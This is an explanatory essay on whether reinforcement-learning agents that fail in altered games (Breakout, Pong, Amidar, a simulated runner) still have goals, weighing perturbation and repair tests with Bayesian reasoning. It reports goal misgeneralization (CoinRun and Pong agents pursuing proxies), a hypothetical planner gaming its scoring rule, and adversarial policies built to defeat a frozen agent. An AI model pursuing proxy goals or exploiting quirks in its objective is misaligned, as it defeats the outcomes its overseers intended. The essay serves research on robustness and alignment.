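# Why failure in a changed environment does not show that an agent lacks goals

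## The inference from brittle behaviour to the absence of goals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what followed. In a video game, the observation is usually the picture on the screen and the reward is the change in score. During play, a learning procedure adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights.

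The standard formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) defines it by five items: a set of states S; a set of actions A; a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a; a reward rule R(r | s, a) that gives the probability of each reward r; and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … These five items describe the task but not what goes on inside the agent that learns it.

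By 2017 agents of this kind had passed human scores in many video games, and researchers had begun to alter the games after training to see how the agents responded. Such an alteration is called a perturbation. An agent is brittle if it performs much worse after a perturbation that looks small or irrelevant to a person. *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), from the AI company Vicarious, describes an agent trained on Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. The agent played expertly, but it floundered when the researchers raised the paddle a little or added a wall. They concluded that what people take for intelligence in such agents is "simply stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues".

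Vicarious was writing about concepts and causes, and did not deny that the agent had a goal. Someone might go further and argue that if a change of a few pixels can defeat the agent, perhaps it never had the goal of clearing bricks, only reflexes that happened to clear them. People have long reasoned this way about animals too. The stock example is the digger wasp, which inspects its burrow again each time an experimenter moves its prey.

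### Three things called a goal

What brittle behaviour shows about an agent's goals depends largely on what "goal" means, since the word can refer to the training reward, a pattern in behaviour or a state inside the agent.

Programmers define the training reward, and the learning procedure uses it to adjust the weights. After training, a network that maps pixels to joystick moves can play without the reward, and it makes the same moves whether or not anyone keeps score. Taken literally, then, "the agent's goal is to maximise its score" describes how the agent was trained and leaves open what the trained policy aims at, if anything.

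In the behavioural sense, an outcome is an agent's goal if we can predict what the agent does in new situations by assuming it pursues that outcome. This idea comes from Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). The situations must be new because a record of the agent's past actions predicts its behaviour equally well in situations it has already met. Shah excludes contrived candidates such as "pick actions that start with the letter A", but admits having no theory of which candidates to exclude.

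Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players. One uses minimax, a search procedure that works through every possible continuation to the end of the game, scores each finished game by the win condition, and picks the move with the best worst-case result. The other looks up its moves in a table covering every position, of which there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683. If the table contains the moves minimax would choose, nobody can tell the two players apart by watching ordinary games. But if the win condition is reversed, so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, while the table player keeps making its old moves and loses, in Shah's words, to "any opponent with half a brain".

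A represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers action towards it, so that changing the state redirects the action. Matthew Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Fred Adams, the dial of a thermostat. When the dial is turned from 18 degrees to 21, the same machinery heats the room to 21. The definition requires only a state with that steering role, so the dial setting qualifies even if critics are right that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything to itself. The minimax player's represented goal is the win condition, which its search uses to score finished games. The lookup table has no represented goal because it is a reflex policy, a mapping from observations to actions in which nothing stands for an outcome. Whoever filled in the table presumably had the goal of winning, but that goal is the author's and not the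 table's, much as the training reward is part of the training procedure.

### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody should defend the crude version of the inference, on which any failure disproves a goal. A person who misses a train had the goal of catching it. A careful sceptic would argue more like this:

1. An agent with a goal, as opposed to a habit of acting in ways that used to produce the outcome, changes its actions when circumstances change and reaches the outcome by another route.
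2. The perturbation left the outcome within easy reach. The paddle still slides, the ball still bounces and the bricks still score.
3. The agent did not adjust, and its score collapsed.
4. A reflex policy fitted to the details of the training game would collapse in just this way, and it would also explain the high scores beforehand.
5. So the agent probably has a reflex policy and no goal.

Much of the argument's force comes from premise 4. One modest hypothesis explains both the agent's expert play and its collapse, whereas anyone who says the agent has a goal has to explain why such a capable player failed when the paddle was a few pixels higher.

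Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious supply figures for premises 2 and 3. They compared an agent trained with A3C, a leading method of the time, against their own Schema Network, which learns how objects affect one another and uses those rules to plan. With the raised paddle, the Schema Network averaged 41.42 points a game and the A3C agent 0.60. So knowledge gained from ordinary Breakout was enough for a system to play the altered game if it held that knowledge in the right form. They then trained an A3C agent that received the identity of objects along with the image. It scored 11.10 with the raised paddle, but with a wall in the middle of the screen it did no better than the agent without the extra information (8.00 against 9.55). A sceptic can fairly cite this against the reply that the agent's only problem was perception.

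The A3C scores with the raised paddle varied by 17 to 20 points either way, and the paper gives no A3C score for the standard game, so a reader cannot tell how far the agent's score fell. Vicarious also ran the comparison on Space Invaders, where a player shoots at descending aliens from behind bunkers, with mixed results. When the bunkers were raised by 3 per cent, the A3C agent's score fell from 44.2 to 34.5, still well above the −9.19 scored by random play. When only a single alien was left, the agent scored 6.94, no better than random play at 7.45. The agent was therefore not uniformly brittle, since it kept more than three quarters of its score after the first change. A sceptic could still say that raising the bunkers happened not to disturb the cues on which the agent's reflexes depend.

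Kansky and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on goals. They trained the Schema Network and the A3C agent on a version of Breakout in which bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one, with the harmful bricks in random places. When they then put all the good bricks on one half of the screen, the Schema Network aimed at that half, while the A3C agent showed no preference. The A3C agent may never have learned to steer the ball towards one side of the screen, because doing so would have brought little reward while the colours were scattered. Its lack of preference therefore need not mean that it was indifferent to the bricks that earned reward, or that it had learned nothing about the colours.

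### Four links between a goal and success

Premise 1 holds only for an agent that has several abilities besides the goal. To reach an outcome in an altered game, an agent has to read its situation correctly (P), predict what follows from the situation and from its own actions (M), have the skill to carry out the required actions (S), and have the outcome as a goal that controls what it does (G). If success requires all four, failure entails only that at least one is missing, and that need not be G.

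When raising the paddle lowers an agent's score, the cause could be any of four failures, which can in principle be told apart. In a perceptual failure, the network misreads the screen, perhaps because it registers a paddle only at the old height. In a model failure, it registers the paddle correctly but still expects the ball to bounce where it used to. In a failure of skill, it would need a movement that training never required. In a motivational failure, it lacks the goal in question, has a different goal, or has the goal but does not act on it. Even a motivational failure does not show that the agent has no goals, since it may be pursuing a different one, as seems to be the case with agents trained on the platform game CoinRun that run past the coin they were supposed to fetch.

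Shah's minimax player copes with the reversal because it takes the rules as input along with the board. Suppose someone reverses the win condition but leaves the old rules in the player's memory. The player still searches thoroughly for three in a row, gets it, and loses, choosing the same moves as the lookup table. An observer would take both for reflex players, even though the minimax player has an explicit win condition and a complete search procedure, and lacks only the information that the rules have changed. Agents that play from pixels are often in the same position, because nobody tells them what has changed.

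In the A-not-B error, a human infant who has repeatedly found a toy at place A keeps reaching for A even after watching someone hide the toy at B. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that such infants meet their criteria for purposive behaviour, and attribute the error to poor coordination among goals and the routines of seeing and reaching that serve them. One can dispute their theory, but it is much harder to believe that an infant who reaches into the wrong place has no interest in the toy.

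### Purposes that fail

A sceptic may answer that the four links treat the goal as a hidden part that could stay intact while everything around it breaks, when being goal-directed *is* being flexible and successful. In the 1940s and 1950s, several philosophers and engineers tried to define purpose in this way, without mentioning minds, so that one definition would cover falcons, kidneys and homing missiles. In his encyclopedia article *Teleology* (1967), Morton Beckner quotes the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's behavioural criterion, "persistence toward the goal under varying conditions", and judges that criteria of this kind are necessary but not sufficient for purpose. If persistence is necessary, then an agent that does not persist has no purpose, and the inference from brittleness holds by definition.

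The theory behind the criterion supports a more cautious conclusion. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) divides the theory into two parts, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. Ernest Nagel, who stated the theory formally, held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, according to how wide a range of disturbances the system can absorb. By that standard, a Breakout agent that meets the ball wherever it falls on the normal screen, but fails once the paddle moves up, is still goal-directed to a low degree, because it can absorb only a narrow range of disturbances.

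A deeper problem is that if observed success makes behaviour purposive, purposive behaviour can hardly fail. Richard Taylor raised this problem in 1950, and Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) belongs to the line of papers that developed it. But a homing missile that chases a decoy still had the aircraft as its target. Chemists can search for an element that does not exist, even though no route leads to that goal, let alone several. Scheffler later described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. Beckner mentions a male moth that follows a female's scent to a surface coated with insecticide. Its homing is as purposive as it would be if the scent led to a female.

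The obvious repair is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. On this proposal, the cat's goal is a mouse because it would chase one if one appeared. A perturbation test applies the same idea in an experiment. For example, researchers raise the paddle to see what the agent does. The known counterexamples to the philosophers' proposal therefore also show ways in which perturbation tests can mislead.

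Tugby gives several examples of an agent that has a goal but fails a test for it. If a cat is waiting for a mouse and its owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, the cat might turn away from the mouse because the test has changed its goal. A bird of prey might live where its quarry casts odd shadows that disorient it, so that it keeps wounding its prey but never kills. The bird still has its goal even though its behaviour fails every time, and its situation is close to that of a game-playing network on an altered screen. The opposite error is also possible. The cat crouching for a mouse would also go for a bowl of cream, so a successful response can suggest a goal that was not guiding the original behaviour.

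Some theorists appealed to an inner representation to settle what the goal is when behaviour cannot, and Adams's thermostat came from this approach. Tugby's book rejects that solution too, and proposes that goal-directedness is a real and irreducible power of certain systems. Without accepting this metaphysical claim, one can still accept the more modest point that patterns of behaviour, actual or hypothetical, may be evidence of goal-directedness without being what it consists in.

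These examples show that an agent can fail and still have a goal, but they give no positive reason to attribute a goal to an agent that has succeeded only in the game it trained on. In each example, the philosopher stipulates the goal or the reader already knows it from other evidence. Cats catch mice on other days, for instance, and engineers know what they built a missile to hit.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

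Another defence does not assume a hidden goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) use "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental in explaining what an agent does. This view suggests a picture that the researcher Joe Carlsmith described, in which a mind has a "goal slot" whose contents could be swapped without changing a separate "goal-achieving engine". Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns a collection of "contextually-activated heuristics" and that people use talk of goals to summarise the resulting behaviour, which is helpful in some cases but not in others.

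Belrose and Pope are arguing against the fear that future AI systems will scheme against their makers, but their view that agents run on heuristics also offers a natural account of brittleness. Heuristics triggered by particular contexts will misfire, or fail to trigger, when the context changes. Belrose and Pope also give a reason to expect heuristics rather than a goal slot. An agent ready to serve any goal has to learn and keep information that its present task never uses, and has to forgo shortcuts that the task allows. This seems a strong reason to expect heuristics in a network trained on a single version of Breakout, but it bears on how plausible a represented goal was before anyone changed the environment.

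Reductionism gives less support to the conclusion that brittle agents lack what people have. The philosophers whom Belrose and Pope cite as sympathetic, among them Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland, hold their views about human minds. If goal-talk is a summary of behaviour in every case, the collapse of a Breakout agent cannot show that it lacks something people have. It shows that the summary "tries to clear bricks" covers fewer situations for the agent than for a person, which is again Nagel's matter of degree. To keep a sharp contrast, the sceptic has to be a realist about human goals. But a realist thinks a goal is something behind the behaviour, so failure is only indirect evidence about the goal, with three other links in between.

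One of Belrose and Pope's own examples counts against the inference. They imagine a hospital planner that has a language model generate possible operation plans, scores each for the likelihood of a malpractice suit, and adopts the plan with the lowest score. Given enough candidates, the planner will find one that exploits quirks of the scoring, such as having the staff clean the operating room continually and never operate. They use the case to argue that an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to overall behaviour. But an explicit objective does control this planner's choices, even though its behaviour would look mindless to a visitor.

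The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related puzzle about whether frogs pursue flies or black dots. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in their usual environment are mostly flies. A frog placed among drifting specks will snap at them and go hungry. This could be a perceptual failure, in which the frog mistook specks for flies, or a motivational one, in which it was pursuing dots all along. Reductionists reply that nothing in the frog settles precisely which it was. On any of these views, the frog's failure to feed does not show that it had no goal.

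### How much a failure should count

If failure is evidence but not proof that an agent lacks goals, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong that evidence is. The calculation needs numbers, and the ones below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Take two hypotheses, that the agent has the goal in question (G) and that it has none (N), and begin with even odds. Suppose that the perturbation spares each of the other three links with probability 0.58, independently. An agent with the goal then succeeds with probability 0.58³, or about 0.2, and fails with probability 0.8. Suppose an agent without the goal fails with probability 0.95, the remaining 0.05 covering luck and reflexes that happen to suit the altered game. After one failure,

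P(G | failure) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46,

and after one success,

P(G | success) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.8.

A success changes the estimate much more than a failure does, because the goal makes success four times as probable, while failure is likely with or without the goal. With these numbers, about eight failures cancel one success. Vicarious argued for its own system in the same way, citing the Schema Network's good play in altered versions of Space Invaders as evidence that it was aiming at the aliens and not just getting lucky.

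An observer's initial estimate of whether an agent has goals matters more than a single failure. A sceptic persuaded by the resources that goal slots require might start with a probability of 0.2 that the agent has goals. One failure lowers that to 0.17, while one success raises it to 0.5. Most of the sceptic's confidence after a failure was therefore there beforehand, and came from knowing how the agent was trained.

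The sceptic is right that failures can add up. Ten of them, if independent, would bring even odds down to about 0.15. But independence is a strong assumption. If the network cannot locate a displaced paddle, ten games with displaced paddles are close to one observation repeated. Ten different perturbations that strain different links would be much stronger evidence. The two hypotheses also leave out an agent with some other goal, which would fail by the tester's measure while doing something else rather well.

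A single failure is strong evidence against a goal when an agent with that goal would almost certainly have succeeded. If the tester has established that the agent registers the altered feature, can predict what follows from it, and performs the necessary movements in other settings, the chance of failure given the goal might be 0.1 instead of 0.8. One failure would then lower the probability that the agent has the goal from 0.5 to about 0.10. Shah's reversed tic-tac-toe is convincing because both players see the whole board, can mark any empty square, and have the new rule available to read. When the table plays on as before, the only remaining explanation is that nothing in it represents winning. The Breakout experiments removed one possible cause of failure by supplying the identity of objects. This makes the remaining failures stronger evidence than the original ones, but nobody checked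 what the A3C agent predicted about the ball or whether it could aim.

The way an agent fails gives information that its score leaves out. An agent that repeats its old sequence of moves whatever appears on the screen is behaving as a reflex policy would. An agent with a goal would do this only if it had lost nearly all contact with its surroundings. Another agent may earn the same low score while continually correcting its course towards where the ball would have landed in the old game, and its failure deserves a different diagnosis.

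## Breakout, Pong and a simulated runner whose failures lie in what they see

When an agent fails after a perturbation, one way to find the cause is a repair test, which fixes the suspected fault and leaves everything else unchanged. If a Breakout agent fails because it misreads the screen, giving it a screen it can read should restore its score without any change to the agent. The input is the easiest part to repair because this doesn't require working on the network's internals.

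The agents discussed here all seem to have failed because of problems with what they see. The evidence is good for a Breakout player and a simulated runner, but much less clear for agents that play Pong.

### A rectangle on the Breakout screen

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained a network on Breakout with A3C, the method Vicarious had used for its comparison. After 43 million frames of play the network scored about 300, which they considered high. They then tested it on four versions of the game with altered backgrounds. One had a brick-sized rectangle in a fixed place, another had a square that moved among three places every 1,000 steps, a third had green lines across the background, and the fourth had diagonal lines down the left side. The paddle, ball and bricks behaved exactly as before,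 but the trained network scored between 0 and 3 on these versions.

The remedy that worked changed this network's input and left its weights θ unchanged. Gamrian and Goldberg trained a second network, G, to redraw each frame t of the altered game in the style of the original, and passed the redrawn frame G(t) to the agent. The agent then sampled its action a from its trained policy π(a | G(t); θ) instead of π(a | t; θ).

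Learning G was harder than it sounds. Nobody had pairs of frames showing the same moment of play in both versions, so the translator could not learn from correct answers. Gamrian and Goldberg used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The first network improves by fooling the second. On its own, this would ensure only that the output looks like some frame of ordinary Breakout. A translator could satisfy the discriminator with a convincing screen that had the ball in the wrong place. They therefore trained two translators together, G₁ from the altered game to the original and G₂ back again, and required a round trip to return the starting image:

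G₂(G₁(t)) ≈ t and G₁(G₂(s)) ≈ s,

where s is a frame of the original game. If G₁ loses the ball's position, G₂ cannot put it back, so the requirement pushes both translators to preserve what is going on in the game. For training images, the researchers ran an untrained agent in each version, and used about 100,000 frames of the altered game.

| Addition to the background | Score on raw frames | Score on translated frames |
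| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The agent got these scores from rather poor pictures. The ball was missing from some translated frames, and bricks were missing or smudged in others.

The table reports a test game for each version and shows the translators at their best. Adversarial training gives no reliable sign of when to stop, so Gamrian and Goldberg let the agent play with different candidate translators and used its score to choose among them. It seems unlikely that this selection gave the translator enough skill at Breakout to do part of the agent's job. The translator learned only from images, which came from an agent that could not play, and picking the best of several finished translators is a very weak way to build a strategy into one.

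Before trying translation, they had tried the usual method, fine-tuning, which continues training the old network on the new game. They trained it for 60 million frames and varied which layers they froze, retrained or reset to random values. At best, the old network took as long to train as a new one. In other cases its earlier training was a handicap. With the fixed rectangle, new networks reliably scored over 300, while old ones struggled to pass 200.

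The old network's weights were enough to score 300 in the altered game once the frames looked like the original game's. Someone who saw only the fine-tuning results could reasonably conclude that the network had learned nothing about Breakout worth keeping. But slow retraining shows how hard it is for one learning procedure to adjust one set of weights, not whether the agent had a goal or even the skills to play.

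Gamrian and Goldberg also tried a less artificial case, the Nintendo driving game Road Fighter. An agent that scored over 10,000 on the first level scored 0 on each of the next three, where the scenery and road width are different. Translating the images from those levels into the look of the first raised its scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. The scores were still lower partly because the later levels had bends that training on the first had not prepared the agent for, and partly because the translator, which had learned from the opening stretches of play, painted unfamiliar cars red. These included coloured bonus cars worth 1,000 points each when touched, which the agent steered around. An observer watching the real screen might have concluded that the agent had no interest in points, when its input showed an ordinary car to avoid.

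More recent agents have the same weakness. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six learning algorithms on altered Atari games. In a comparison covering 15 games, most human players scored as well or better after the changes. A Breakout agent trained with PPO, a widely used method that came after A3C, fell from 391 to 4 when they coloured the paddle and ball red, but scored 413 when they coloured all the bricks red instead. This agent therefore depended heavily on the look of the paddle and ball, which it has to locate at every moment, and hardly at all on the look of the bricks. An agent trained with IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate network, fell from 303 to 76 after the change to the paddle and ball.

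### A runner that falls over untouched

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reports a stranger failure, produced without changing the rules or the input channel. In a simulated game called You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it crosses a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. Neither robot has a camera. Each receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, so the runner "sees" the blocker only as a set of joint positions. The runner had trained against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps.

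Gleave and colleagues froze this runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The new blocker dropped to the ground and lay there in contorted postures. It never stood up or learned to block, yet the runner fell over without any contact between them. The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker that tried to get in the way.

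For the repair test, they replaced the numbers describing the opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The masked runner won 99 per cent of its games against the blocker that had been beating it. But it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which actually tried to block it. That blocker's share of wins rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The mask had removed information that helped the runner against the ordinary blocker but harmed it against the other.

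Unfamiliarity alone was not enough to defeat the runner. Gleave and colleagues tested it against a blocker that moved at random and a limp one that exerted no force. The runner had trained against neither, yet each won less than 1 per cent of games. The researchers also recorded the activity inside the runner's network and fitted a statistical model to what was normal for it. The contorted blocker produced the least normal activity, but the random one came close. Defeating the runner took postures that a learning procedure had selected because they worked against this particular network. The control results were less clear in another of the games, a penalty shoot-out, where random and limp opponents won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

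The original defeats are hard to blame on a lack of skill or of a tendency to head for the line, since the runner showed both as soon as the opponent's position was masked. But masking does not show how the position data caused the defeats, because it would prevent at least two kinds of failure. The runner may have misread a prone opponent as an upright one close by, which would be a perceptual failure in the strict sense. Or it may have registered the posture correctly and tried to counter a tackle that never came, which is closer to a model failure.

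To ignore a misleading input, an agent must be able to tell that it is misleading, and nothing in the runner's training had taught it to do that. A sceptic could object that an agent that wanted to reach the line would ignore an opponent lying on the floor, and Gleave and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner never loses by having more information. But the runner could want to reach the line and still lack the ability to ignore the opponent.

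Retraining had mixed results here too. Further practice against the contorted blocker cut that blocker's wins from 87 per cent to around 10, but left the runner unable to deal with the ordinary one. Practice against both worked better, although the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of games against this runner, up from 48. When Gleave and colleagues trained new blockers against the retrained runners, the new blockers won at least as often as the first had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them. A mask would presumably not help against a physical obstacle. Researchers later used a similar attack on KataGo, a program far better at Go than the runner was at running.

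### Pong agents that watch the other paddle

Pong is a simple video version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen, the first to 21 points wins, and the reported score is the margin, from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Pong agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of objects with their coordinates, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no comparisons. Because the tree was readable, they discovered that it oddly relied on comparing the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's, and made little use of information about the ball.

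Relying on the opponent's paddle is sensible in ordinary Pong, because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the opponent's height and the ball's. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a steadier guide than the ball itself.

Networks that play from pixels appear to have learned the same shortcut. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Maps showing which parts of the image influenced the pixel networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone relying on them would have thought the networks were playing Pong in the expected way.

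In a second version, the opponent remains visible but stands still after returning the ball, and moves again once the agent has hit it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, built this version by overwriting the opponent's position in the game's memory whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. A PPO agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, compared with −20.1 for random play. An agent trained on the altered version from the start scored 18.1, so the idle opponent had not made the game hard.

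Both groups describe this as a fault in the agent's goal. *HackAtari* lists it as goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal, an outcome that happened to coincide with the rewarded one during training. On this reading, the agent wants to be level with the other paddle. Blüml and colleagues suggest another reading when they write that the agent uses the opponent's paddle "to estimate the vertical position of the ball". In that case, the agent is trying to return the ball, and the paddle is only a cue to the ball's position that stopped working.

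The way agents win points in ordinary Pong is evidence against the simplest version of the proxy-goal reading. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a ball hit with the middle of the paddle comes off flat and is easy for the opponent to reach, so the agent has to hit it with the last few pixels at either end. An agent that only wanted to be level with its opponent would presumably have long rallies and win few points. These agents win by 16 points or more, so they must be placing the paddle slightly off-centre from the ball in a way that wins points. But a reflex policy could also do this with a rule such as "stay a few pixels above the other paddle".

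Hiding or stopping the opponent cannot settle which reading is right, because the agent would miss the ball on either one. If the opponent disappears, an agent that uses it as a cue loses its information, and an agent that tries to match it loses its target. If the opponent stands still, the first agent is misinformed and the second follows its target to a useless place. Replacing the opponent with a dummy paddle that stays level with the ball would not separate the readings either. Both agents should recover, because following the dummy returns the ball whatever the reason for following it. The same difficulty arises with Fodor's frog, whose snapping is consistent with aiming at flies or at black dots.

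A better test would use the moments when the opponent's position carries no useful information. The dummy paddle could move at random while the ball travels away from the agent, then track the ball as it returns. An agent using the paddle as a cue has no reason to copy the random movement, whereas an agent that aims to match the paddle should follow it. Experimenters could also check whether the network registers the ball's position when the opponent is idle, for instance by trying to read that position from the network's internal activity. If the position is available to the part of the network that chooses actions, and the agent still stays beside the idle paddle, missing information would be a weak explanation for its failure.

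A sceptic can explain the decision-tree agents more simply than either account does. These agents received the exact coordinates of the ball, but their rule made little use of them. In the branch that Delfosse and colleagues display, the tree compares two heights and picks a direction. Nothing in that branch represents returning the ball, winning a point or matching the paddle as a goal. If the rest of the tree is similar, it is a reflex policy, and even saying that it has a cue or a target overdescribes it. Whether this is also true of the pixel networks is unknown, because nobody can read their rules in the same way.

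Pong agents also differ in how much they depend on the other paddle. In the 2025 tests by Blüml and colleagues, a PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent was idle, while an IMPALA agent's fell only from 9 to 6. It seems that training often leads agents to this shortcut but doesn't have to.

### Removing the background before training

If agents fail because they give weight to the wrong parts of the picture, one remedy is to train them on a picture that contains only objects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this. Object masks black out everything except the objects. Binary masks also replace each object with a white box. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type on a separate layer. The most abstract input, a semantic vector, replaces the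 picture with a list of the objects' properties, such as their positions. Blüml and colleagues trained a PPO agent on each kind of input in ordinary Pong and then changed the opponent.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Idle opponent | Hidden opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pixels | 21 | −4.38 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
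| Planes | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| Semantic vector | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

All six agents had perfect scores in ordinary Pong, so a tester could not have predicted from those scores how differently they would cope with a changed opponent. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the agent given a ready-made list of positions did worst, even though it did not have to find the ball in an image. A policy can be given the position of every object and still rely on the wrong one. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masked agents did better because their networks process nearby parts of an image together. The ball touches the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle does not, which would make the ball easier to learn from.

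Each agent trained with its own kind of input from the beginning, so these results show that a different agent can avoid the fault. They are not repair tests, and they leave open what was wrong with the first agent. Masking works very well against changes of appearance. When the researchers recoloured the fighters in a boxing game, the pixel agent's score fell from 96 to −2, while the score of the agent with binary masks fell only from 99 to 96. Masking can do badly when the way a game works changes, because it hides the background even when the background matters. In River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, masking removes the river from the picture because it does not count as an object. The masked agents still learned the course and scored about 8,000. When the researchers straightened the river, the score of the agent with object masks fell to 2,904, while the pixel agent,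 which could see the banks, still scored 6,689.

### When the game itself has changed

Painting a rectangle behind the bricks makes a familiar situation look unfamiliar, and a translator can show the agent that situation in its usual form. Other perturbations change the situation itself. When the Pong opponent is idle, for example, each frame still looks like ordinary Pong, so a translator has nothing to correct.

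Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied such changes in Amidar, a game in which the player walks around a grid patrolled by five enemies and earns reward the first time it visits each line segment. They wrote their own copy of the game so that they could edit its state. In their opening example, they filled in one segment before play began. The agent started slightly closer to finishing the board, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten.

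Witty and colleagues then filled in up to four segments, started the player somewhere else, added a segment, removed enemies, or moved one enemy along its path. Filled segments and new starting places hurt performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and often had not covered one segment when the game ended. The researchers also trained new agents on the altered games. These agents reached 77 per cent of the ordinary score with filled segments and 90 per cent with new starting places, so the altered games were playable.

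The agent in these experiments chooses actions by estimating future reward, which allowed the researchers to compare its estimates with what it went on to get. For a state s, they defined the value estimate error as

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v(s),

where v̂(s) is the network's estimate of the reward to come and v(s) is the reward the agent can actually expect if it continues with its policy. In ordinary play the errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. On the altered boards the network always overestimated. An agent that stands still while its network predicts a good score has something wrong with its predictions, which makes this look like a model failure. But Witty and colleagues also found that the boards on which it did worst produced internal activity far from anything in training, as if the network did not recognise them. In a network that goes straight from pixels to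 predicted reward, there may be no point at which misreading stops and misprediction begins.

Translation is not a general remedy here because any familiar picture would be false. If a translator showed a displaced enemy in its usual place, the agent could walk into the real one. If it showed the player at the usual starting point, the agent would choose moves for a place where it was not standing. The filled segment is an exception. A translator that showed it as empty might well restore most of the score, since the agent could follow its old route and lose only the reward for that segment. The agent would succeed because it was misled about something that happens not to matter, much as the mask misleads the runner about where its opponent is.

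More varied experience did help in Amidar. An agent that began each training game with 50 random moves scored almost twice as much on the altered boards as one that did not. The random moves varied how each game started, but both agents trained with the same reward, so it is hard to explain the difference by saying that training gave only one of them a goal.

### A lookup table would recover too

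A sceptic can accept all of these results and still doubt that they are evidence of goals. Suppose Shah's two tic-tac-toe players, minimax and the lookup table, both receive the board as a picture. If someone changes the noughts to a colour that neither player can handle, both fail. If a translator then restores the old colour before the picture reaches them, both play perfectly again, even though the table has no more of a goal than it had before.

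The point applies especially to the Breakout experiment. If the rules of the game are unchanged and a perfect translator restores the old observations, the policy faces exactly the game it trained on, so it must do as well as before, however it works internally. Gamrian and Goldberg could not have known in advance whether a translator could learn to translate from unpaired images, or whether the agent would still play well despite the translator's mistakes. The agent's tolerance of those mistakes rules out a lookup table that needs every pixel to match, but not a network of reflexes that treats similar pictures alike.

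The invented figures from the earlier calculation (even odds, and a probability of failure of 0.8 with the goal and 0.95 without it) show what a repair test accomplishes. Suppose the test establishes that the perturbation had broken the agent's input, and that this was equally likely to happen to either sort of agent. An agent with the goal was then bound to fail, and the 0.8 becomes 1:

P(G | failure, broken input) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

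The recovery after the repair doesn't change the estimate further, because agents with and without the goal both recover. The estimate, which the failure alone had lowered to 0.46, is back where it started, except for a small allowance for an agent without the goal succeeding by luck. A sceptic who began at 0.2 returns to about 0.21. A repair test therefore cancels the failure's apparent evidence against a goal but provides no evidence for one. The sceptic has to give up the argument from brittleness but can keep any doubts based on how the agent was trained.

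Positive evidence has to come from what the agent does in situations that are still new after the repair. Road Fighter offers a little of this evidence. The roads were still an unfamiliar width after the translator restored the familiar look, and Gamrian and Goldberg report that the agent drove fast, stayed on the road, avoided some of the cars and recovered from collisions. A table of first-level positions would have had no entry for many of these situations, but a few general driving reflexes, such as steering away from the nearer edge, might have handled most of them.

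## CoinRun agents that run past the coin

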